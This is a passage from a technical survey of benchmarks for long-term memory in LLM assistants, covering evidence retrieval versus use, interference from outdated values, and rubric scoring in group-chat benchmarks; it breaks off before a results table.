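Suppose a search finds all the evidence for 70 of 100 questions. The model correctly answers 56 of those 70 (80%) and 6 of the other 30 (20%), the latter by guessing or from partial evidence, so its accuracy is 62%. A perfect search would raise accuracy to 80% if the other 30 questions were no harder than the first 70. With the original search, a model that never misread its evidence would answer all of the first 70 correctly, which would raise accuracy to 76%.

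The oracle condition measures P(correct | found) by giving the model the evidence, which makes P(found) equal to 1. The result is usually somewhat too high, because a real search also returns irrelevant messages that can mislead the model. The full-context condition also gives the model all the evidence, but the model still has to locate it, so a wrong answer may also come from failing to find the evidence. *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores access to evidence and use of it separately, with up to 326 million tokens of material.

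### "How many different doctors did I visit?"

*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) follows this LongMemEval question through every step of a search system. The user asks it on 30 May 2023, after 45 sessions containing about 78,000 words. The answer is three: a primary care physician, an ear, nose and throat specialist, and a dermatologist. The evidence is in three sessions from 20 to 22 May.

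Neither keyword search nor dense retrieval found any of the three sessions. A simpler version of the system, which read only the ten sessions that dense retrieval ranked highest, replied that the history recorded no doctor visits. The user could not have told from this reply that the search had failed.

The full system adds a looser search by meaning, which returned all three sessions containing the evidence as candidates. Another model then scored each candidate by reading it together with the question. The system kept the original ten sessions and used these scores to add six more. The evidence sessions were in positions 13, 15 and 16, so recall was 0 at k = 10, one third at k = 13 and 1 at k = 16.

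Ordinary software had listed nine phrases that might be relevant, including one about renewing a passport, but the answer model, Claude Opus, still had to count correctly. One specialist, Dr. Patel, came up in two sessions, and the user had also mentioned a colonoscopy that was only under consideration. Opus counted Dr. Patel once, left out the colonoscopy and answered three.

This question is an extreme case. Only ten evidence sessions in the whole benchmark came in solely through the looser search, and three of them belong to this question. But the full results also show a benefit from passing more sessions to the model. Chanhnourack had GPT-6.1 Sol answer all 500 questions twice, once from at most ten sessions and once from the full system's output, which contains up to sixteen sessions, an index of possible evidence and extra instructions.

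| Was all the evidence in the first ten sessions? | Questions | Correct from the first ten | Correct from the full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 466 | 443 | 445 |
| No | 34 | 11 | 29 |
| Total | 500 | 454 | 474 |

The ten-session version found the evidence for 93.2% of questions. It answered 95.1% of those correctly and 32.4% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 90.8%. Almost all the improvement came from the 34 questions with missing evidence. The index and instructions may have helped with those, but they apparently did little when the evidence was already there. Chanhnourack developed the system on these 500 questions, so it may find less of the evidence in a new set.

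Finding the right messages isn't enough if the model answering the question is weak. The full search output contained all the evidence for 491 questions, yet the number of correct answers ranged from 93 with Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, a small model, to 479 with Claude Opus. The small model therefore got at least 398 questions wrong despite having all the evidence. Chanhnourack couldn't rule out that a fault in how the model was run caused some of these errors. The four strongest models differed much less, with between 465 and 479 correct answers.

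### One message or several

The most detailed comparison for group conversations is in *EverMemBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its 2,400 questions cover five simulated office projects of about 845,000 tokens each, which the three tested models can read in full. *EverMemBench* compares full context with four memory systems, MemoBase, Mem0, Zep and MemOS, which passed the model only about 1,000 to 3,000 tokens per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models. Of the four memory systems, it includes only MemOS, because MemOS had the best average with every model.

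| Question type | GPT-4.1-mini, full context | GPT-4.1-mini, MemOS | GPT-4.1-mini, oracle | Gemini 3 Flash, full context | Gemini 3 Flash, MemOS | Gemini 3 Flash, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 83.6 | 71.4 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 69.0 | 98.1 |
| Multi-hop | 2.4 | 18.9 | 98.0 | 26.5 | 10.8 | 88.4 |
| Duration of a task | 7.0 | 15.7 | 60.0 | 45.0 | 20.7 | 54.3 |
| Applying an earlier rule | 63.4 | 69.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 81.8 | 99.3 |
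| Noticing a conflict with a rule | 25.1 | 52.0 | 86.7 | 98.4 | 87.6 | 98.1 |
| Using the current rule | 42.5 | 45.2 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 99.2 |
| Average of all nine types | 37.4 | 42.6 | – | 72.6 | 59.3 | – |

The average includes three question types, about people's style, skills and role, that have no oracle score because the evidence is spread over too many messages.

Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 97.65% of the single-fact questions with full context, so it can reliably find one message among 845,000 tokens. On multi-hop questions, which follow a person's work across several group chats, it scored only 26.51%, but it reached 88.37% when given the evidence. GPT-4.1-mini improved even more, from 2.41% to 97.99%.

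In Hu and colleagues' oracle results, two of the three models could combine the messages once they had them. This suggests that the main difficulty for these models was gathering all the messages from the history, although Hu and colleagues call it "not a recall problem but an integration problem". The third model, Llama 4 Scout, did have trouble combining the messages, and scored 37.35% even with the evidence, often because it refused to answer when the evidence looked fragmented.

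The abstract of the paper's third version adds to the confusion by stating that "even oracle models" achieve only 26% on multi-hop questions. In the paper's results table, 26% is Gemini's score with full context, and Gemini's oracle score is 88%. Readers of the abstract could conclude that models can't combine evidence they already have, but two of the three models do it well.

The low multi-hop scores aren't a hard limit either. *Propose, Verify, Commit* (2026) compares six systems on the same 249 multi-hop questions. One answered 74.7% correctly and the other five at most 3.6%, though three of those five correctly answered between 79.8% and 84.0% of the single-fact questions. A good score on single facts therefore doesn't mean a system can gather several.

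MemOS raised GPT-4.1-mini's average by about 5 points and lowered Gemini's by about 13. A short selection helps a model that handles long input poorly, but it leaves out evidence that another model could have found by itself. The single-fact scores give a rough estimate of how often MemOS missed the necessary message. Both models were almost always right when they had the evidence, and these answers are hard to guess, so accuracy should be close to P(found). MemOS therefore supplied the necessary message for only about 70% of these questions.

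Missing evidence may also explain much of the fall in accuracy, described earlier, as questions span more group chats. The questions designed to cross groups are the multi-hop ones, which almost every system fails because it lacks the evidence. Hu and colleagues instead attribute the fall to the difficulty of keeping track of people across groups.

Questions about how long a task took are hard even when a model is given the evidence, partly because some of that evidence is confusing. Giving Gemini the evidence raised its score by only 9 points, to 54.3%, so better search would help Gemini much less on these questions than on multi-hop ones.

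### Two studies that disagree about the main problem

Yang and colleagues conclude that search is the main problem in group conversations. They sorted the results for 185 answerable questions from each of two industries, finance and technology. They counted a wrong answer as a retrieval failure if the system's search hadn't returned the message containing the answer, and as a reasoning failure if it had. Depending on the system, retrieval failures occurred on 41% to 79% of the questions, and reasoning failures on 7% to 24%.

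The benchmark probably overstates the share of failures that come from retrieval, because it keeps only questions that a baseline retrieval system got wrong. Some of the reasoning failures may also be retrieval failures, because a multi-hop question needs a second message that helps identify the right one, and the system may have missed that second message.

Term ambiguity questions are an exception to their conclusion. Even when the search returned the right message, nearly every system answered fewer than 40% of them correctly. In the earlier example, a model that receives the engineer's message about the PPO run may still not identify it as the answer to the manager's question about the alignment work. The percentages for individual systems are rough, because the two industries have only 88 such questions and each system found the right message for only some of them.

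When the right message was found, BM25 had the highest average accuracy in both industries. BM25 passes on the original text, so this suggests that rewriting messages can make evidence harder to use as well as harder to find. Rewriting had one advantage in finance, where Hindsight answered some questions correctly without retrieving the key message. Its notes combine information from several messages, which can raise P(correct | not found).

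In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion for conversations between one user and an assistant. They tested 13 systems on 835 facts and false leads from the histories of 20 users, asking about each fact repeatedly as the history grew. To find the source of the errors, they took 300 questions and found that a simple dense search could reach the session with the evidence for all but 21 of them. In their main analysis, the original answer was right for 59 of the 300 questions and wrong for 220 where the search had reached the session.

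Long and colleagues then took the questions that each system had failed even though the relevant session was reachable, and gave GPT-4o-mini the evidence directly. It answered between 80.4% and 83.9% of these questions correctly, depending on the system. They conclude that memory systems fail mainly because they don't use reachable evidence, which happens about ten times as often as evidence being unreachable.

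The two studies disagree largely because they define "found" differently. Yang and colleagues check what each system's own search returned, while Long and colleagues check what a separate search could have returned. So if Mem0 never stored a fact, or stored it but failed to retrieve it, Long and colleagues count the error as unused evidence, whereas Yang and colleagues would count it as a retrieval failure. The high oracle scores fit this explanation, since a small model answered most of the questions once it had the evidence.

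The result for plain dense retrieval better supports Long and colleagues, because that system uses the same embedding model as the separate search. Plain dense retrieval also failed on 220 of the 279 questions with a reachable session. But reaching a session doesn't guarantee that the model receives the relevant sentence, and a question about how something changed may need other sessions too. The safest conclusion is that most of the evidence was still in the history and easy to search for, but the systems often didn't present it in a form the answer model could use.

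MemTrace also shows how much accuracy depends on what the question asks about a fact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for questions about a fact's current state and for questions about how it changed. "Early" is the average of the first two of eight checkpoints in the growing history, and "late" is the average of the last two.

| System | Current state, early | Current state, late | How it changed, early | How it changed, late |
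|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, full context | 66.0 | 39.7 | 31.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, full context | 68.8 | 32.7 | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| HippoRAG | 69.7 | 45.4 | 33.0 | 13.4 |
| Mem-T | 58.9 | 40.4 | 47.2 | 19.8 |
| Mem0 | 50.1 | 31.5 | 9.6 | 8.2 |

No system scored above 20% on late questions about change. Describing a change requires finding at least two states and putting them in the right order, so missing one makes the answer wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether the age of the facts or the length of the history lowered scores more, because both increase between checkpoints.

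Systems that look careful because they often decline to answer can also fail to use what they have stored. Mem0 declined 99.3% of questions about things the user had never mentioned, but when a question contained a false statement about the user, it corrected the mistake only 14.6% of the time and usually declined to answer. BM25 declined almost as many of the questions about unmentioned things (96.4%) and corrected 76.7% of the false statements.

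### Better search, and how much to return

A system can find more evidence by improving the text it searches or by returning more results. Wu and colleagues tried both on the 1.5-million-token version of LongMemEval. Across all their comparisons, adding extracted facts to the searchable text raised recall by an average of 9.4% and accuracy by 5.4% in relative terms. Adding key phrases instead of facts lowered recall for single rounds from 58.2% to 47.8% when the system returned five results.

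Returning more results had mixed effects. In the table, the searchable text always includes the extracted facts, and the figures are percentages.

| What the system returns | Evidence found | GPT-4o accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 64.4 | 65.7 | 56.6 |
| 10 rounds | 78.4 | 72.0 | 57.2 |
| 5 sessions | 73.2 | 71.4 | 53.0 |
| 10 sessions | 86.2 | 70.0 | 49.0 |

Retrieving ten sessions instead of five raised recall by 13 points but made both models slightly less accurate. Whole sessions contain a lot of irrelevant talk, which cancelled the benefit of the additional evidence. When single rounds were retrieved instead, a similar rise in recall improved GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 6 points but hardly helped the much smaller Llama model. Recall alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing how much to retrieve.

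For questions about time, Wu and colleagues also filtered by date. A language model identifies the period the question refers to and removes everything outside it before the search. If Marta asks on 12 March what Jonas said about food last week, the system would search only messages from the previous week. If the model gets the period wrong, the filter removes the evidence needed to answer the question.

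When GPT-4o chose the period, recall on single rounds rose by a relative 11.3% on average across four comparisons. Most of that gain came from one comparison, where recall rose from 55.0% to 72.2%. In another, recall fell from 49.9% to 49.5%. When Llama 3.1 8B chose the period, recall often fell, because the model missed or invented time references.

When GPT-4o was given only the evidence, its accuracy still varied by up to 10 points depending on the format of the evidence and whether the model took notes before answering. Taking notes and using a structured data format worked best. Taking notes also raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 74.4% to 84.8% when it was given only the evidence, but lowered it from 33.4% to 28.6% when the model had to find the evidence in the 115,000-token history.

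### Searching the surrounding discussion

A group often makes a decision over several messages sent close together, and some of those messages share no words with a later question about it. If someone asks which day the dinner is, a search may find Marta's original proposal but miss a reply like "Sunday suits me". T-Mem, the system from Guo and colleagues, looks for such replies in the discussion around its first results.

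BM25 first returns 36 messages. T-Mem sorts them by topic and groups those that are close in time, then calculates the density of each group:

density = number of messages / max(time span in hours, 2)

T-Mem searches further only where there are more than 0.25 matches an hour. Three matches within six hours average 0.5 an hour, so T-Mem would search that period and the 12 hours before and after it. Two matches ten hours apart average 0.2 an hour, so it would not search around them. Dense retrieval then ranks the messages in the chosen periods, and a language model reads up to 100 of the highest-ranked and keeps those that help answer the question.

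T-Mem then arranges the messages into trees that show how they are related. A later message can update an earlier one or expand on it, and a message that does neither starts a new tree. In the dinner chat, Marta's message proposing Saturday would start a tree. Owen's message about Sunday would update her proposal, and Marta's agreement would expand on Owen's message. The answer model receives the messages in this order with the links labelled, so it doesn't have to infer that Sunday replaced Saturday.

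Guo and colleagues measured the two steps separately on GroupMemBench. When each system returned 36 messages, T-Mem found 72.8% of the key evidence, compared with 61.5% for HippoRAG and 56.6% for BM25. Returning 48 messages raised HippoRAG's share only to 62.5%. T-Mem uses more computation than BM25, however, because it has a language model read many candidates for each question, while BM25 doesn't use a language model.

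To test the trees alone, they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the same BM25 results either as a list in date order or as trees. Trees improved accuracy by 4.4 points with 36 messages and by 7.6 points with 48. Accuracy with the list peaked at 50.7% with 36 messages and then fell, while accuracy with trees peaked at 55.7% with 48. Since the evidence was identical, the comparison directly measures how much presentation affects P(correct | found). It also shows that a model can use more results when it is shown how they are related.

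Both steps contribute to T-Mem's overall score of about 63%. Removing the search of surrounding discussions lowered accuracy by 6.0 points with GPT-5.5 and 6.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while removing the trees lowered it by 4.2 and 5.2 points. With GPT-5.5 on EverMemBench, T-Mem scored 79.5% and the next-best method, HippoRAG, scored 71.0%.

T-Mem relies on labels that real chats may not have, such as the topic of each message and the phase of the project. When Guo and colleagues removed both labels from the search and the trees, accuracy with DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 62.7% to 60.4%, still almost 6 points above HippoRAG. It is harder to know how much T-Mem benefits from the way the conversations were generated. GroupMemBench's software is more likely to generate replies to recent messages, so related messages tend to be close together. Real group discussions often cluster in time too,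 but someone may answer a question three days late, and T-Mem's extended search could miss that reply.

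## When older or competing details displace the right one

An assistant can find the right person and the right topic and still give the wrong answer, because the history contains several values for the same detail. Suppose Owen lives on Mill Street when the group chat begins, then moves to Park Road, Station Road and finally Harbour Street. If the assistant answers "Mill Street" when asked where Owen lives now, old information has blocked new, which psychologists call proactive interference. If it answers "Harbour Street" when asked where he lived at the start, new information has blocked old, which is retroactive interference.

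### Hundreds of changes in one list

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) measured proactive interference with lists made up almost entirely of changing values. Each list has up to 46 categories, such as visual art, tools and landform. In the main experiment, every category receives between 3 and 400 values in turn, shuffled among the other categories' values. For example, visual art might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat. At the end, the model has to give the latest value for each of the 46 categories.

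Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates, n:

accuracy ≈ a − b · log n

Accuracy therefore falls about as much between 10 and 20 updates as it does between 100 and 200. Larger models lost accuracy more slowly (a smaller b), while the size of the context window made no significant difference. All but one of the medium-sized models fell from perfect accuracy to zero by 400 updates.

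The kind of error also changed as the number of updates grew. With few updates, a wrong answer was usually one of the values just before the latest. With more updates, the models returned much older values. With the most updates, they increasingly gave values that weren't in the list, although many wrong answers still came from the first few updates.

More updates also make the list longer, so Wang and Sun ran a second experiment that kept the list length fixed and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories, but its accuracy was below 5% with 46. Length alone can't explain the drop, but the experiment doesn't show that old values caused it either, because each category had the same number of old values throughout and giving 46 answers takes more work than giving two.

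Telling the models to forget the earlier values hardly helped, raising accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates. The errors then clustered around the values just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting an invented question and answer about the earlier values, as if that task were finished, and presenting the remaining updates as a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it had with 30 to 45 without this change. They finished testing in May 2025, so the scores are for models that are now old.

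### The first value or the latest

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models similar lists and asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged 24.6% on first values and 3% on latest values.

To compare whole models, Chattaraj and Raj calculated the area under each accuracy curve. If A(N) is the percentage correct with N values per category, then

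score = ∫ A(N) d(log₁₀(N + 1)), from N = 3 to N = 300

The logarithm stops the longest lists from dominating the score, and a perfect model would get about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest values, by an average of 69.5 points, so earlier values interfered with recall of later ones (proactive interference) more than the reverse.

The reported effect size is d = 1.73, which is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of the gaps across models, here about 40 points. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large. The figure doesn't measure how many times more errors proactive interference causes. The gap also varies considerably between models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0.

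The o1 score of 22.0, which o4-mini also got, looks suspicious. A model gets exactly this score if it answers everything correctly with three values per category and nothing correctly with ten or more. It would be strange if o1 could recall the first of 300 values but never the latest of ten. Missing or badly formatted answers may explain some of this, since the models returned no value in 42.5% of their errors on latest values.

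The layout of the lists may also favour first values. Each list appears to start with all 46 of them, so a model can answer by copying the opening lines, while the latest values are scattered among other updates. Chattaraj and Raj argue that using identical lists rules out a difference in search difficulty, but it doesn't remove this difference in layout. The direction of the result is very consistent, though the design probably accounts for some of its size. In comparable experiments with people, new information usually disrupts old information more than the reverse.

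Chattaraj and Raj also report that more than 97% of wrong retrievals carried no sign of uncertainty. This figure seems to count only explicit refusals as signs of uncertainty, and those appeared in roughly 360 of 15,162 errors. But in about 45% of the errors the model gave no value, which a user would probably notice. The other 55% or so are more worrying because the model gave a wrong value without a warning.

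The two papers' findings differ on invented values. Chattaraj and Raj found them in only 0.2% of errors on latest values, so the last stage that Wang and Sun describe may depend on the models or on how researchers classify the errors.

### From lists to conversations

Lists are useful because they contain little besides the competing values, but they also leave out the context people use to tell those values apart. In a group chat, Owen might write, "We're on Harbour Street from Monday, the old flat flooded", which gives a speaker, a date and a reason to discard the old address. A person's address also wouldn't change 300 times in a group chat, and people rarely ask for 46 details at once.

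Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran tests closer to conversation in *When Context Changes*. They first controlled for length more cleanly by comparing prompts in which a value changes with equally long prompts in which it doesn't. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was nearly perfect when values didn't change. When they did, it made 333 errors, of which 331 were old values of the right detail and none was invented. This is better evidence that old values, rather than length, cause the errors.

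They then wrote conversations of 384 message pairs about topics such as meeting rooms and delivery routes, in which one detail had 256 old values. GPT-4o returned an old value in 32 of 36 conversations, even when it reasoned briefly first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly, but in the 39-model comparison GPT-5 scored only 99.2 out of 188 on latest values. Having to list 46 details instead of one probably explains much of the difference, so those results are a poor guide to how often a strong model will get a single detail, such as Owen's address, wrong.

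Strong models still fail when each change depends on earlier ones. Guo, Fang and colleagues also built warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations that move items between 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the final state and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's failed responses hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received the final state directly. But following an item through a chain of moves takes calculation as well as memory, and few chats require it. In tasks with changing requirements, four reasoning models chose the best booking or schedule in 88 to 95 of 96 cases.

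Wording matters a great deal. In a set of dialogues about preferences, someone mentioned an old preference again shortly before the question.

| Wording of the late mention | Qwen2.5-7B correct | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 12.3% | 79.7% |
| Says the preference is no longer current | 62.5% | 98.5% |

Some of the errors with ambiguous wording are debatable, because a person who mentions an old preference again may have gone back to it. Even so, saying plainly that a detail was out of date helped these models far more than the "forget" instruction helped the models tested on Wang and Sun's lists.

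People often don't say when a detail they gave earlier has stopped being true. If Owen writes that he has broken his leg, an assistant should stop suggesting that he cycle to dinner, even though he never withdrew his remark about cycling everywhere. *STALE* (2026) tests 400 cases in which a later fact invalidates an earlier one without an explicit correction. Models that identified a memory as outdated didn't always act on the new information, and they often accepted questions that assumed the old fact was still true.

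### Why a model picks the old value

When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, its internal state usually still contained the current one. Guo, Fang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the current value from the model's internal state just before it answered. On these errors, the classifier gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%, compared with a few per cent when they shuffled the labels.

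They explain the errors with a simplified model of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the next word. If the current value has attention score s_c and the k old values have scores s_1 to s_k, the chance of picking the current value is

P(current) = e^(s_c) / (e^(s_c) + e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_k))

If the current value gets ten times as much weight as each old value, P(current) is 10 / (10 + k), where k is the number of old values. That is 91% with one old value, 50% with ten and 9% with a hundred. The probability falls because the old values' combined weight grows while the current value's weight stays the same.

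The researchers tested their explanation by shifting attention towards the current value, which raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 16.5% to 95.2%. This result supports the explanation, but the method isn't yet practical because separate software first had to identify the current value, and that software relied on the fixed patterns of the test dialogues.

### Updates and deletions in a longer chat

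MemOps, the July 2026 benchmark by Hao and colleagues, tests changes in ordinary task-related chats between one user and an assistant. It divides memory into operations:

- Remember stores a new fact.
- Update replaces a fact that the user has corrected.
- Forget removes a fact at the user's request and leaves related facts alone.
- Reflect draws a limited conclusion from several clues.
- TrajectoryOps combines several of these over time.

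Each type of distractor targets a particular mistake. A stale value is a detail the user has since corrected, such as Saturday for the dinner. A same-target distractor is about the same thing as the question but doesn't answer it, such as the time of the dinner when the question is about the day. A "recency-top" distractor is a prominent recent item that a system might choose just because it is recent. For example, if Marta writes on 11 March that Saturday would have been nicer, a system that relies on the latest message to name a day would wrongly answer Saturday.

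The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each operation, with the evidence conversation alone (short) and with the full history (long). The retrieval and memory systems use the long setting.

| System | Remember | Forget | Update | Reflect | TrajectoryOps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short | 90.2 | 89.8 | 87.7 | 74.6 | 85.6 |
| GPT-4o, long | 86.8 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 75.6 | 73.7 |
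| Claude Sonnet 4.5, short | 94.6 | 87.5 | 91.6 | 89.8 | 94.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long | 81.1 | 73.5 | 83.8 | 75.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, short | 93.6 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 86.9 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, long | 82.6 | 76.8 | 84.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| BM25, whole sessions | 89.7 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 90.0 | 78.5 |
| BM25, single messages | 75.7 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 68.3 | 44.4 |
| MemOS | 86.0 | 77.0 | 80.2 | 76.9 | 72.9 |
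| Mem0 | 64.5 | 58.0 | 51.0 | 55.0 | 42.4 |

With the full history, updates were no harder than new facts for Claude and Qwen. A model judge found outdated values in 2.9% to 7.5% of the relevant answers in the short setting and 1.6% to 3.9% in the long one, and the rate fell for all seven models that read the full text. Most of the accuracy that models lose in a long chat must therefore have a cause other than outdated details. These results differ greatly from those for the lists, probably because a user in MemOps corrects a detail a few times at most and makes each correction clear.

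Stale values were more common when a system passed on fragments, at 13.6% for single messages and 10.2% for Mem0. A message like "Make that Sunday" means little without the messages around it, which may be why BM25 scored 30 points higher on updates when it returned whole sessions. MemOS also keeps longer passages than Mem0. Hao and colleagues work at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, so an independent comparison of the two would be useful.

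The assistants had more trouble with deletion. In the long setting, between 11.6% and 26.8% of their relevant answers revealed something the user had asked them to forget. Scores dropped most between the short and long settings on questions about a detail's successive states, with GPT-4o falling from 86.6% to 39.0% and Claude from 92.7% to 59.8%. Both still picked the right value from a set of named alternatives about 98% of the time.

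### Keeping both values or overwriting one

The GroupMemBench results suggested that a memory system can mishandle a change in two ways. It may accumulate entries, storing both Mill Street and Harbour Street without marking which is current. Or it may overwrite Mill Street with Harbour Street, which loses the right entry if the new one was a mistake. *MoM* (2026) sorts most existing memory systems into these two designs.

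*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses facts about public figures and organisations that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When a system stored every version of a fact and used dense search, the top result was outdated for 53.0% of 468 questions.

Putting the newest version first doesn't solve the problem. Murshed compared two systems whose top statements matched on every question and were current for 98.9% of the questions. One system had deleted the old versions, and the other returned them lower down.

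| Answer model | Old versions deleted | Old versions included | Old versions included, with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.3% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 97.9% | 68.4% | 95.7% |

The old versions lowered Qwen's score by 65.6 points, although both systems put the same statement first. Showing the year of each statement removed the loss entirely for Qwen and almost entirely for GLM. For simple facts like these, a system can therefore keep old versions if it also keeps the dates and passes them to the model.

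Existing memory products don't always separate current facts from outdated ones. Graphiti correctly marked old facts as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search didn't use those marks. When Murshed changed the search to use them, the answer model's accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. Mem0's behaviour has changed between releases. Version 0.1.118 checks whether a new statement should update an old entry, while version 2.0.11 only adds entries, so reports on whether Mem0 overwrites old entries should give the version. Neither version returns a date that shows when a fact was true.

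Overwriting requires a system to recognise that two statements describe the same fact, which is difficult. Murshed tested a common method that replaces an entry when a new one is similar enough. The method put the current fact first for 85.9% of questions when every statement used a person's full name, but for only 51.3% when later statements used short forms such as a surname. Group chats are harder still, because people write "she's moved again" or "it's Sunday now". A mistaken match can also delete unrelated information. In a system that lets a language model edit nearby entries, Qwen2.5-14B deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention.

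*Attention Is Not Retention* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026) proposes a compromise called a version chain, which links new values to old ones much as SpeakerMem-R1 does. The system files each fact under its subject and attribute, such as "Owen, address", and returns the newest value by default. In a small test of how models handle corrections without such a chain, GPT-5.2 gave only the latest phone number, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned the old number too. Zahn and colleagues count Claude's answers as failures, which seems harsh, since an answer that gives the old number and says it has changed is correct.

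### A change of mind or a disagreement

A version chain can make a disagreement between two people look like one person changing their mind. If Jonas writes that the Thai restaurant is expensive and a week later writes that it is cheap, he has changed his mind, and an assistant asked for his opinion should answer "cheap." If Marta writes the second message, she and Jonas disagree, and the assistant should still answer "expensive." But a chain filed under "restaurant, price" would treat both cases as an update. *MemFail* (2026) states the general rule that a memory system should overwrite outdated facts and accumulate compatible ones. To apply this rule to a group conversation, the system has to track who wrote each message.

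Several benchmarks separate changes over time from other conflicts, but only for one user at a time. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes 121 cases in which a person's behaviour keeps shifting, 193 in which a preference depends on the situation, and 227 in which sources disagree, such as the user's own account and an official record. In its tests, memory systems often kept the topic of a conflict but lost the times and sources needed to make sense of it. *MemConflict* (2026) also scores changes and contradictions separately, for 12 invented users, and *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) compares sources such as a planner and a device log. Jonas and Marta can both be right about what counts as expensive, whereas a disagreement between a diary and a fitness tracker has a true answer, at least in principle.

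None of the benchmarks here measures how often systems mistake one member's opinion for a correction of another's, though the group benchmarks come closer. SocialMemBench's questions about changed preferences each concern one member. In GroupMemBench, Yang and colleagues describe knowledge update as a test of incompatible preferences held by different users, but they base each question on a documented change of decision, such as a rescheduled deadline. The best score on these questions, 27.1%, therefore measures how well systems follow a group's changing decisions.

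## From recalling a detail to using it for the right person

If Owen asks the assistant what Leila is allergic to, the right answer is "peanuts", and a grader can check it against Jonas's message. If he writes "Suggest three starters we could share on Sunday", any three starters that Leila can eat will do. But the request doesn't mention Leila or allergies, so the assistant has to work out that an old message about the kitchen matters. It could answer the allergy question correctly and still recommend chicken satay with peanut sauce.

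Hu and colleagues built GroupAssistBench from real Chinese group chats with a working assistant. It tests both abilities on the same conversations. The recall items are questions about the history, and the use items are requests for help that depends on it.

### Facts found in real conversations

The benchmark has 2,395 items from 50 groups. Their chats range from 68 to 4,442 messages and total 80,299. Members planned trips, took classes, shared hobbies and coordinated projects. The researchers received the chats with names already replaced and messages reworded to remove personal details.

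Hu and colleagues took the facts from the conversations themselves rather than planting them. They first found 10,191 requests that members had made to the assistant. A language model answered each request twice, once with the earlier conversation and once without it, and the researchers kept the 7,926 requests where the history clearly improved the answer. A model then listed the facts that a good reply depends on and quoted the message that established each one. Software rejected any quotation that didn't match the message word for word.

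Members had asked about only some of the things they had discussed, so the researchers also generated new requests for the remaining facts. They placed each new request 20 to 200 messages after the last fact it needed. Of the final items, 1,374 test recall and 1,021 test use. Each falls into one of three types:

- A single-memory item depends on one fact, such as the purpose of the group.
- A distributed item depends on two or more facts. In 56% of these items, the facts come from at least two members.
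- A conflicting item also includes a value that the group later replaced, and the request gives no hint that anything changed.

Three human annotators reviewed 120 items, and at least two of them accepted 115. The annotators didn't check whether each list of necessary facts was complete, because that would have meant reading the whole chat up to the request. So a reply may use a relevant fact that isn't on the list and get no credit for it.

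### Scoring a reply that has no fixed answer

The recall score is the share of the reference facts that the answer contains. For use, each request has its own list of criteria, called a rubric. A reply earns 2 or 3 points for each necessary fact and 1 or 2 for each requirement of the task, such as a concise format. It loses 1 to 3 points for each specified mistake. If w_j is the weight of criterion j, and m_j is 1 when the reply meets it and 0 otherwise, then

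S = Σ w_j · m_j / (sum of the positive weights)

An assistant meets a penalty criterion by making the mistake it describes. Hu and colleagues based the penalties on 97 complaints that members had made to the assistant, such as "not three, I did four sheets". The assistant had distorted a fact in 24 cases, misread somebody's current situation in 23, broken an agreement or ignored someone's stated identity in 21, contradicted an earlier statement or plan in 17, and used an outdated value in 12.

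One request requires the assistant to explain how a group's plan for an anniversary video changed, then write a production brief. The group first proposed a five-minute retrospective but settled on a three-minute montage of highlights. An assistant could describe the original proposal and correctly identify who argued for a shorter video, but still write a brief for a five-minute one.

| Criterion | Weight | Met by this reply |
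|---|---|---|
| Gives the final plan of three minutes, timed to the highlights | +3 | No |
| Names the members behind the time limit and its rationale | +2 | Yes |
| Gives the original five-minute proposal | +2 | Yes |
| Explains why a shorter montage replaced the retrospective | +2 | No |
| Presents all the changes in order | +1 | No |
| Treats the five-minute proposal as current | −2 | Yes |

The positive weights add up to 10, so the score is (2 + 2 − 2) / 10 = 0.2. Without the penalty it would be 0.4. The rubric's other two penalties don't apply to this reply.

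A reply earns the points for a fact only if it states that fact. A reply that suggested three peanut-free starters for Leila without mentioning her allergy would lose those points, even though the starters would suit her. The use score therefore undervalues an assistant that uses a fact correctly without stating it.

### Good recall, poor help

Hu and colleagues tested 14 set-ups: four models with full context, four retrieval methods and six memory systems. GPT-5.6-terra wrote the answers for all the retrieval and memory systems, so its own full-context result is the fairest comparison for them. The table gives average scores for 11 of the 14 set-ups.

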